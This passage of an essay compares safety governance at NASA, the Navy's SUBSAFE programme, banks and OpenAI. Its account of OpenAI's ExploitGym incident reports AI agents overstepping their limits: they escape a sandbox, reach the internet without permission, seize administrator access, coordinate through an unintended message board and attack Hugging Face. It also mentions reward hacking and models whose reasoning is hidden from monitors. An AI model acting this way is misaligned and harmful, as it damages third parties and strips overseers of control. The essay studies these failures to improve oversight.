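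The case for drift at NASA therefore rests on the record of its decisions, which is fairly strong because many of the warnings date from before the accident and were not invented by investigators afterwards. The record also shows that drift can reverse. By early 2000 NASA had accepted that the staff cuts had gone too far, and it began hiring several hundred people. But the board found that inadequate concern about unexpected behaviour, a silent safety programme and schedule pressure had all returned just before the second disaster. The journalist Graham Warwick quoted one board member, Stephen Turcotte, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," and the board recommended an independent engineering authority.

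### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An *agent* is a model equipped with software tools so it can work through long tasks on its own. OpenAI had switched off some of the agents' safeguards to measure their full ability, and was relying on a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, to contain them.

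According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note in a shared internal service asking other agents for a file it needed. Other agents began to reply, which created a message board that nobody had intended. By 26 May, agents were using the service to reach the internet without permission. Around that time, a team inside OpenAI noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access.

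On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was "not required". Agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before and kept it for more than a week.

Late on 4 July, the volume of agent activity crashed the service. The next day, responders found the administrator-level break-in. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness the agents had used and put a rebuilt version online. But the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered, although staff had seen it in May and again in June.

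OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had regained internet access through a different weakness and built a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, where they obtained credentials and copied private code.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

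Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but couldn't identify the model. OpenAI, which did not yet know that its own models were responsible, contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. On 19 July, a separate alert led OpenAI staff to stop the ExploitGym runs, which they connected to the attack the following day. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and later stopped all training of the model mainly responsible.

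### Drift, or a new kind of failure?

Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described OpenAI's report as an account of warnings the company had missed or failed to act on. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's commitments to its non-profit mission, called the attack "foreseeable and avoidable". The group also noted that nobody outside the company knows whether the board's Safety and Security Committee heard about the earlier escapes.

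The alert of 27 June is easy to pick out now that we know what happened. The staff on call saw it among whatever other alerts they were handling, and OpenAI's report doesn't give the number of similar alerts that turned out to be harmless. OpenAI concedes only that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have prompted a faster response. One of the outside investigators later wrote a personal post titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Her surprise is some evidence that experts didn't expect such an attack, but we don't know what she would have expected if she had seen the June alert.

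However, stopping the run could have been the right decision even if an attack was very unlikely. Suppose that 1 in 500 such alerts comes before a break-in that would do $50 million of harm, and that stopping a test costs $20,000. Each stop prevents $100,000 of harm on average, so staff should stop every time, even though 499 of every 500 stops will be unnecessary. These numbers are invented, but pausing an internal test is usually much cheaper than delaying a product. The 27 June advice is therefore open to criticism even if nobody could have predicted what followed.

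The defence that the danger was clear only in hindsight is also weaker for the later decisions. In May, staff had seen some odd behaviour. By 5 July they knew that agents had taken control of an internal service, and the company resumed testing two days later.

It is harder to tell whether this was drift. At NASA, engineers had examined and accepted O-ring damage over several flights, but OpenAI describes the July attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents going on the offensive without authorisation. The company also says that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. Its staff had few precedents to judge it by, so on 27 June they may simply have misjudged something new.

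But part of it was familiar, because AI developers have long dealt with *reward hacking*, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well without doing the task properly. OpenAI calls this a long-standing problem and says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has seen. Staff who were used to models cheating on tests could easily have seen the message board as more of the same. If so, they missed a new problem partly because they had come to tolerate an old one, which is close to what Vaughan described. This is an inference, since the report doesn't record what the staff were thinking.

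The resumption on 7 July fits the pattern better. OpenAI had made a serious repair to the weakness it knew about, but the agents were still inclined to look for a way out, and a different weakness gave them one. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had warned that organisations that repair the technical fault after an accident tend to make a further mistake, "the belief that the problem is solved".

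Rasmussen's model also needs a pressure that pushes work towards the boundary, and the available evidence doesn't identify one. OpenAI describes the decision to resume in one sentence and gives no reason for it. The pressure may have come from a launch schedule. It may equally have come from safety work, since ExploitGym tests how dangerous a model is before release, and stopping it delays the results. Wijk and colleagues can't determine which, because OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies were outside their scope and almost all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. Almost all the information about the history of the decisions therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

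One of OpenAI's changes since the attack addresses the burden of proof, which was misplaced before *Challenger*. When an automated monitor raises a severe alert, the safety, security and research staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so doubt now counts in favour of stopping. The rule will probably produce many pauses that turn out to be unnecessary, and each will give someone a reason to ask for a longer time limit or a less sensitive monitor.

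## Safety offices with the power to refuse in the navy, spaceflight and banking

Since 1963 the US Navy has also treated doubt as a reason to stop, by refusing to certify a submarine without proof that the work on it met safety requirements. Its record is a long test of whether safety can remain a priority in an organisation whose main purpose is something else.

The Navy adopted the rule after the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy never established the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the likely sequence in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. A pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, and spray caused short circuits that shut down the reactor. Ice then blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the boat up.

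*Thresher* had about 3,000 joints of this type. During its last stay in a shipyard, inspectors tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of them and found 14 per cent substandard. At that rate, the whole boat would have had more than 400 bad joints. The inspectors tested only as many joints as they could without delaying the submarine, on what was called a "not-to-delay vessel basis", so the yard put the schedule ahead of safety.

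### What SUBSAFE requires

Within two months the Navy created the Submarine Safety Program, known as SUBSAFE. It covers only keeping water out of a submarine and getting the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Engineers mark the structures and systems that are critical to SUBSAFE's two aims, and the strict rules apply to these.

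Every piece of work inside it must leave a record, such as a weld form or a pressure-test result, signed by the person who did the work. The Navy calls these records *objective quality evidence* and will not certify the submarine without them, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to sail, whereas NASA had put it on the engineers who wanted to stop the *Challenger* launch. It also eases the multitask problem, because a missing record is as visible as a missed delivery date.

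Three offices at the Naval Sea Systems Command share control:

- The *programme manager* gets the submarine built or repaired and answers for cost and schedule.
- The *technical authority*, made up of engineers with formal responsibility for particular subjects, sets the requirements and decides whether to allow an exception.
- The *safety and quality office* runs SUBSAFE and audits the organisations that do the work.

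To certify a submarine, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official with the other two offices present. Any of the three can halt the process until someone resolves the problem. They all belong to the same command, so none is independent of the Navy, but the programme manager, who has a deadline to meet, can't overrule the other two.

Certification continues after the submarine sails. Anyone who later opens up a system inside the boundary must document the work and show that the system again meets the requirements. Auditors check a sample of each submarine's records and also examine the shipyards, the engineering offices and the Navy's own headquarters.

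Every year, staff watch a video about *Thresher* and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, while a trainer reminds them that people were dying as it happened. Many designers and senior managers also go to sea on a submarine's first trials, so they share the risk they approved.

### Losses and lapses

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. Between SUBSAFE's creation and October 2003, when Sullivan testified, the Navy lost one, the *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. The submarine was not SUBSAFE-certified, and Sullivan said the evidence suggested a cause that the programme would not have addressed.

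SUBSAFE probably saved submarines, but a simple before-and-after comparison may exaggerate how many. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 in the 40 years after 1963, so luck can't explain the difference. But the old rate is an average that goes back to early boats and includes two world wars. If better designs had already cut losses to one every eight years by 1963, the Navy would have expected to lose five submarines over the same 40 years, with about a 4 per cent chance of losing no more than one.

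SUBSAFE also grew lax, but unlike NASA, the Navy caught the problem before it led to another disaster. In the mid-1980s, after two decades without the loss of a certified submarine, a senior review group found "complacency fostered by past success". Staff had begun to treat firm requirements as goals. The Navy had ordered an evaluation of the programme in 1984. In 1985, 22 years after the programme began, it had set up the separate safety and quality office, one of the three offices that can halt certification. The loss of *Challenger* in 1986 made the work more urgent.

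The reforms did not catch a fraud that began at about the same time. Elaine Thomas was the director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, that made steel castings for submarine hulls. She falsified strength and toughness test results from 1985 to 2017 (KNKX, 2022). The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) reports that the fraud affected more than 240 batches of steel, about half of what the foundry produced for the Navy, and that the parts went to 30 submarines. The Navy spent nearly $14 million assessing the danger.

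A laboratory employee discovered the altered test cards in 2017. The foundry's owner, Bradken, told the Navy about them but then misleadingly suggested that nobody had committed fraud, according to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020).

An auditor who reads a signed test card can't tell whether the number on it is true unless someone tests the steel again. Objective evidence protects well against forgetting and corner-cutting, but much less well against lying. Anyone who certified an AI model from the developer's write-up of evaluation results would have the same problem.

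In September 2024 the shipyard at Newport News, Virginia, disclosed faulty welds, and its president said that some welders had knowingly broken the procedures. Fellow workers discovered the problem (Stars and Stripes, 2024), not the Navy's auditors. *Navy Says 26 Ships Affected by Faulty Welds at Newport News Shipyard* (2024) lists three affected ships already in service, two of them attack submarines. According to Air Force Times (2024), the Naval Sea Systems Command, acting as technical authority, judged that the welds were not on parts that affect safety and that the ships could operate.

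### Who owns the requirement, who can waive it and who pays

NASA began studying SUBSAFE in August 2002, six months before it lost *Columbia* (NASA, 2003). The accident investigators then included SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors among their models. Naval Reactors is a joint organisation of the Navy and the Department of Energy that looks after the Navy's reactors from design to disposal.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the nuclear Navy had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight years, so a project manager can't easily wait for a more lenient director. Staff write down the reason for every technical requirement, which helps their successors judge whether an exception is safe. If nobody objects to a proposal, managers have to criticise it themselves. Since 1996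 Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 people about the *Challenger* accident, while NASA had not used its own accidents to train new engineers.

The board thought the most important difference was who made the decisions. At NASA, the shuttle programme controlled the schedule, the budget, the technical requirements and the waivers. A *waiver* is formal permission to fly despite not meeting a requirement. The shuttle had 3,233 waivers for components whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill its crew, and more than a third of them had not been reviewed in ten years.

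The board recommended that NASA give these powers to an *independent technical authority*:

| | Shuttle programme in 2003 | Navy model | Board's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the technical requirements? | The programme | The technical authority | The technical authority |
| Who grants waivers? | The programme | The technical authority | The technical authority alone |
| Who pays the people who check? | Largely the programme | A source separate from programme management | NASA headquarters |

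In the release example, an executive with a launch date could no longer shorten the three-week test to twelve days on her own. She would have to ask engineers who own the requirement and whose budget doesn't depend on the launch, and they would have to sign the exception.

In 1990 Congress's audit office found that the safety offices at NASA's centres got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. It suggested that NASA fund them centrally, but NASA had still not done so when *Columbia* broke up.

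The board thought a separate safety office wasn't enough to fix this. At Naval Reactors, the engineers responsible for the requirements are also responsible for safety, so safety doesn't depend on reviewers who join late and know less about the design.

The board's other model was the Aerospace Corporation, which independently verifies that rockets are ready before the US Air Force launches them. About 2.9 per cent of the rockets launched under this system failed, against 14.6 per cent in the commercial sector. The figures don't adjust for differences between the rockets, so they can't show how much of the gap came from the checking.

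### Do strong risk officers make banks safer?

The Navy has only one SUBSAFE, which makes it hard to separate the programme's effect from everything else the Navy did. There are many banks, and they differ in how much power they give to the people who monitor their risks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013), Ellul and Yerramilli used those differences to see which banks fared better in the financial crisis. They studied 72 listed American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which together held 78 per cent of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

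They gave each company a yearly score for the strength of its risk management, using six measures:

- whether it had a chief risk officer, or someone equivalent, responsible for risk across the whole company
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how large that person's pay was, leaving out shares and options, relative to the chief executive's total pay
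- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the companies

The researchers combined the measures using principal component analysis, which sets each measure's weight by how the measures vary together. The share of companies with a chief risk officer rose from 40 per cent in 1994 to 100 per cent by 2008, so later differences in the score came from rank, pay and the board.

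Ellul and Yerramilli mainly measured *tail risk*, the average fall in a company's share price on its worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. Companies with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, and a smaller proportion of their loans went bad. A score one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average) was associated with about 11 per cent lower tail risk. When they compared each company with itself in other years between 1995 and 2010, the figure was 13 per cent. For an average company, that means its shares would fall about 4.1 per cent on a very bad day instead of 4.7 per cent.

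Cautious banks may choose strong risk officers, in which case they would have taken fewer risks even without them. One of Ellul and Yerramilli's own results supports this explanation. The companies with the highest tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in the following years, and they did not strengthen it more than other companies did. A bank's willingness to take risks therefore seems fairly stable over time.

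Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the effect of any caution that stays constant, but a bank might become more cautious and so both cut its risks and promote its risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore predicted each bank's risk-management score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. They reasoned that a bank partly follows its peers for reasons that have little to do with its own appetite for risk. Higher predicted scores still went with lower tail risk. However, banks of similar size may also have changed together in other ways, particularly after a 1999 law loosened the limits on their business. Ellul and Yerramilli think that the strength of risk management and a bank's underlying caution both matter, and that it is very difficult to tell their effects apart.

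It is also unclear what the risk officers stopped, because the score measures their status and none of its six parts records whether they could block a trade. The link between high scores and holding fewer risky mortgage securities lost statistical significance once the analysis controlled more fully for company size. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight, the lower tail risk and smaller share of bad loans in the crisis were associated mainly with the board's oversight. The study is therefore better evidence for taking risk seriously at the top of a company than for giving one office a veto.

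Shareholders gave companies little encouragement to manage risk well in good times. Companies with strong risk management had better share returns during the crisis, but not in ordinary years.

### Reliable organisations or normal accidents

Researchers disagree about how much these arrangements can achieve. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents will happen, however good the management, in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and where trouble spreads too fast for anyone to step in. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others in the *high-reliability* school studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers, that do dangerous work with few accidents. They concluded that good design, training and management can make up for human error.

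The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety*, using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found enough close calls to side largely with Perrow. Backup systems make an organisation more complicated and can create new ways to fail. People also have reasons to remember a near miss as a success.

SUBSAFE's record can't settle the argument between Perrow and the high-reliability researchers. Perrow said that accidents were inevitable in the long run, not that they would be frequent, so several decades without one are compatible with his theory. The high-reliability researchers chose organisations that already had good records, as the Columbia board did when it looked for models. To know how much the structure contributes to safety, we would also need to know how often organisations with the same structure fail.

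Both sides could also cite the steel fraud as evidence. The Navy had several layers of checks, but they relied on the same false test results, so they gave much less protection than the same number of independent checks would have. But none of the 30 submarines sank, and a laboratory worker eventually exposed the fraud.

The Columbia board drew on both schools. It wanted NASA's staff to believe they could prevent serious accidents, because people who think accidents are inevitable may accept risks they could have removed. It also warned that adding another protective layer is not always the best choice. Leveson and Dulac (2009) contrast the two schools with engineering, where designers can often remove a hazard instead of adding a safeguard against it, for example by making a plug that fits only the right socket. An AI developer does something similar when it tests hacking agents on machines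 with no internet connection instead of adding another monitor.

### How far an AI developer resembles the Navy

An AI developer shares two of the conditions that helped SUBSAFE. Developers themselves describe the hazard as severe, which gives staff a reason to accept strict rules. The developer also has central control, at least until it publishes a model's weights. It can stop a training run or withdraw a model from its customers, so it could enforce a safety office's refusal.

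A developer could also copy SUBSAFE's narrow scope. It might start with one requirement, that agents under test can't reach the internet, and forbid anyone to restart a test after a breach until an independent engineer has certified the repair. This rule would have applied at OpenAI on 7 July, when evaluations resumed after the break-in, but it would have helped only if the engineer had tested the whole barrier and not just the repair.

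AI developers would find the Navy's stable technology harder to copy. The Navy changed its submarine safety criterion 37 times in 11 years before it wrote the manual that was still the basis of the programme in 2003. It could then apply what it had learned to each new class of submarine, because seawater presses on all of them in the same way. AI developers replace their models within months, and a new model may be dangerous in a way that the old tests were not designed to detect.

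AI developers also lack agreed standards. Engineers know how strong a hull casting has to be, but nobody knows what score on an evaluation makes a model safe to release. Objective evidence could prove that staff had run the three-week test and recorded the results honestly, but not that a model that passes is safe. A technical authority at an AI developer would therefore have to rely more on judgement, which managers under pressure can dispute more easily than a measurement.

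Finally, the Navy has military rivals but no commercial ones. It restricted the depth of all its submarines after *Thresher* sank, even though this was the middle of the Cold War, but it did not risk losing customers to a competitor while it repaired them. Banks do compete for customers, so they are the closer comparison, and Ellul and Yerramilli's results suggest that strong risk management can do some good under competition. However, the losses they measured fell on the banks' own shareholders, who therefore had a reason to want a risk officer to prevent them. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on other people, so a developer's shareholders have less reason to support an office with the power to refuse.

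## Safety teams inside AI developers

An *internal safety team* is the staff a developer employs to find and reduce the dangers of its own systems. These teams often have to rely on persuasion. At OpenAI, for example, safety researchers can test a model and advise against releasing it, but someone else makes the decision.

Many offices in the US government are in a similar position. The law professor Margo Schlanger ran one of them, the Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties at the Department of Homeland Security, from 2010 to 2012. She then wrote a general account of how such offices gain and lose influence.

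### Influence without authority

In *Offices of Goodness*, Schlanger (2014) considers agencies that must respect a value that constrains their main mission. Police forces, for example, have to prevent crime without violating anyone's civil rights. The sociologist Philip Selznick called such values "precarious values". Congress can try to protect one by giving employees throughout the agency reasons to care about it, or by giving more say to another organisation that already does. Schlanger studies a third method, setting up an office inside the agency to promote the value. She calls this an "Office of Goodness", whatever value it promotes.

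Her main case was her own former office, whose job was to make a security department respect people's rights. An earlier version of *Offices of Goodness* (2013) examined disputes over four issues: information-sharing about the Occupy protest movement, searches of travellers' laptops at the border, Border Patrol agents helping local police with Spanish, and the National Counterterrorism Center's retention of data.

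An office like this can influence decisions before they are made by sitting in working groups, giving advice, training colleagues and sometimes holding *clearance authority*, which means that decisions must go through the office first. Afterwards it can review programmes and investigate complaints. It can also seek support outside the agency by talking to affected groups, publishing documents and reporting to Congress.

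The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule reviewed the article for Jotwell and was struck by how much these modest tools could achieve. Officials have limited time and attention, so they often neglect a value because nobody in the room thinks of it. One person who raises it can change the outcome without the power to give orders. The office can also alert outsiders, and managers who want to avoid that may address an objection before the office raises it. But Vermeule thought such offices might be helpless against people who deliberately disregard the value.

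This limit matters in the release example. If the people planning the launch forgot that one evaluation takes three weeks, a safety researcher in the meeting can remind them, and they will probably change the date. If they know about the evaluation and want to skip it, a reminder won't help much. She then needs either the authority to stop the launch or someone outside the room whose reaction the executives care about.

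Schlanger was more worried than Vermeule. She thought these offices were always at risk of having no influence or of adopting the agency's outlook. Avoiding one can make the other more likely. Colleagues may stop inviting an official to meetings if she objects to everything. An official who objects only in serious cases keeps her place, but may gradually come to see fewer cases as serious. Schlanger concluded that an office's influence and commitment both depend on support from outside the agency, for example from Congress, the White House, the courts, campaign groups or other agencies.

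She had run the office, so she knew its work from the inside but also had a reason to think it mattered. Her case studies can show how an office influenced a decision, but not how often such offices succeed.

The executives who create an AI developer's safety team are usually the same people it is supposed to restrain, and they can also close it. By contrast, Congress can create a civil rights office to restrain a federal agency and later ask the agency's head why they ignored the office.

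### The promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a safety team called Superalignment, to be led by two of the company's most senior researchers, Jan Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The team had four years to work out how to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) warned that such systems could lead to human extinction.

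OpenAI also promised computing power, or *compute*, and said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Safety researchers need a lot of compute because they have to train and test models themselves, and the rest of the company usually wants it too.

OpenAI promised alignment work a share of the computing capacity it had in July 2023, not any it added later. Suppose it had 100 units then and reserved 20 for alignment for four years. If its total capacity doubled every year, those 20 units would be 10 per cent of the total after one year and 2.5 per cent after three. OpenAI could keep its promise in full while the share for safety fell by seven-eighths.

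OpenAI apparently didn't give the team even the fixed amount of compute it had promised. In May, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) anonymously that the team had never received it. Leike, who had just resigned, said something similar under his own name. "Sometimes we were struggling for compute," he wrote, and the research was getting "harder and harder" to do. He thought the company should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

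Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team and spread its work across the company. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes the reply from Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. They wrote that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes, and that delaying releases to meet the safety bar would be fine. They don't mention the missing compute in the quoted reply.

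OpenAI could argue that alignment work by other teams counts towards the 20 per cent. In its 2023 announcement, the company dedicated the compute to the problem of alignment, called the new team its "chief" bet and said that many other teams would contribute. To check this, an outsider would need a record of how much compute each team used and for what purpose.

The promise failed in a way Schlanger's theory would predict. The team had famous leaders and a public commitment, but nobody outside management could make the company provide the promised compute. NASA's safety offices had a similar weakness, because they got most of their funding from the activities they were supposed to oversee.

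Staff also left. In an August interview with Fortune (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that the number of people at the company working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year. He suspected that many of those who left shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to building such a system and wasn't ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks, and said communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish.

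His numbers are one critic's estimate and depend on whom he counted as safety staff. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. If he was roughly right, nearly half the group had left and taken much of its knowledge of earlier disputes with them.

### Reorganisation after reorganisation

OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team had worked on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for very capable AI.

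By then OpenAI had created another team, Mission Alignment, to promote its stated mission. Altman announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead it. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist". He announced in July that he was leaving the company after nine years.

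Some people gave up safety jobs for reasons other than protest. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had taken over the Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, he gave up the post in 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team. He said he had grown distant from hands-on work and wanted to build things again.

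The largest change came in July 2026, when Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, according to Maxwell Zeff of Wired. Glaese, previously vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, replaced him as interim head and reported to Glaese.

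Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them sooner, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Wired that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. If a release cycle lasts only weeks, a team that first sees a model near the end has little time to change anything. But the short cycle is also a safety concern. Chen's solution adapts safety work to the pace of releases, whereas an office with the authority to stop releases could have insisted on a slower pace.

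Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. OpenAI also had three heads of safety systems between 2024 and July 2026, whereas the director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight years. Frequent changes are a problem in themselves, because someone who has run safety for only a few months may not know which exceptions the previous head refused, or why.

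Other senior people left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who had been there for less than a year, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. The chief revenue officer, the former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy also gave up their jobs at around the same time, the deputy for health reasons, so the departures don't by themselves show that OpenAI was clearing out people who might object. One of Axios' sources called them an overdue removal of underperforming leaders.

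OpenAI has also merged teams unrelated to safety. In November 2026 it broke up its robotics team and moved the researchers under Chen, according to Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*. The company had decided that its general-purpose models could handle robotics without a separate team, and Altman was urging staff to abandon "side quests".

The safety mergers could therefore be part of a company-wide habit rather than a sign of particular hostility to safety. They could still do more damage than the robotics merger, because safety researchers sometimes have to tell the head of research to stop. Robotics researchers didn't have that role, and they can go on building robots after joining a larger research group.

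### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A company spokesperson told ETV Bharat, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

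Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Her article, which relied on the Financial Times, originally argued that no single team now had a complete view of the risks. A day later its publisher, The Next Web, added OpenAI's denial and admitted that it should have asked the company for comment first. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at that point.

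Having someone whose job is to judge the combined risks matters more than whether a safety "team" still exists. If a model is fairly good at both hacking and biology, the cybersecurity lead might find its hacking ability tolerable and the biology lead might find its biological knowledge tolerable, although the combination would be more dangerous than either. Each lead would be making a reasonable decision about part of the problem, as the ferry company's staff did before the Zeebrugge disaster.

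Jain could make the combined judgement, since all the leads report to her, but she also runs the rest of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reported in July that OpenAI still had a separate head of Preparedness, hired earlier in the year. The August statement names only Jain as in charge of the leads, so it is unclear what the head of Preparedness was responsible for by then.

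### The dismissal of three researchers

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had been arguing inside the company about one of the few clear conflicts between safety and capability.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Staff can read it to see what a model is trying to do, as OpenAI's researchers did when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. A company might build a more capable model by letting it do more of its reasoning internally, but then staff would have less to read. Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper on this danger, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

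By August 2026 Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't see. He circulated it among colleagues and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. He also shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research. He said OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt.

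On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI dismissed them.

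OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described. It also said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it forgives good-faith mistakes.

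The researchers dispute this. In an open letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking the story and argue that it damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Greenblatt also denies being the source. Each of the three gave a different account of the complaint against them:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the outside group that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him only verbally that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added.
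- Balesni said OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets.
- Wang said OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she says, she reported it within minutes. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself.

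CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes a post in which Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired the researchers for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interest of OpenAI as a corporation".

The public evidence isn't enough to determine who is right. OpenAI had a real leak to investigate, and disappearing messages destroy records that would show whether someone was responsible. The researchers have an obvious interest in presenting themselves as innocent. But OpenAI has not published its evidence for the larger breach it alleges, so outsiders cannot verify the claim.

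Both accounts could also be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI enforces less strictly against people who cause less trouble. An investigator could test this by comparing how OpenAI treated them with how it treated employees on non-safety teams who had used Signal to talk to outsiders about their work. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, so only someone with access to its records, such as the board, could make the comparison.

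Even if the dismissals were fair, they may discourage other safety staff from speaking up. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure they aren't doing the same. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise concerns. This is second-hand evidence from an interested party, but such fear would be a natural reaction. OpenAI staff seem to have been willing to disagree openly before, since the letter mentions that 394 of them signed a petition on slowing the pace of AI development.

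The case shows that safety teams at AI developers can't seek outside support as easily as Schlanger's civil rights office, which could report to Congress as part of its normal work. Safety researchers who look for allies outside the company are talking to people who aren't supposed to know its secrets, so managers who strictly enforce confidentiality can unintentionally cut the safety team off from its supporters. Clear rules would reduce the problem, and the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

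The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports an earlier case. In 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had been on the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on safety for a time. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever, who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove Altman. As in 2026, the alleged offence was leaking, and an internal dispute made it harder for outsiders to tell the real reason.

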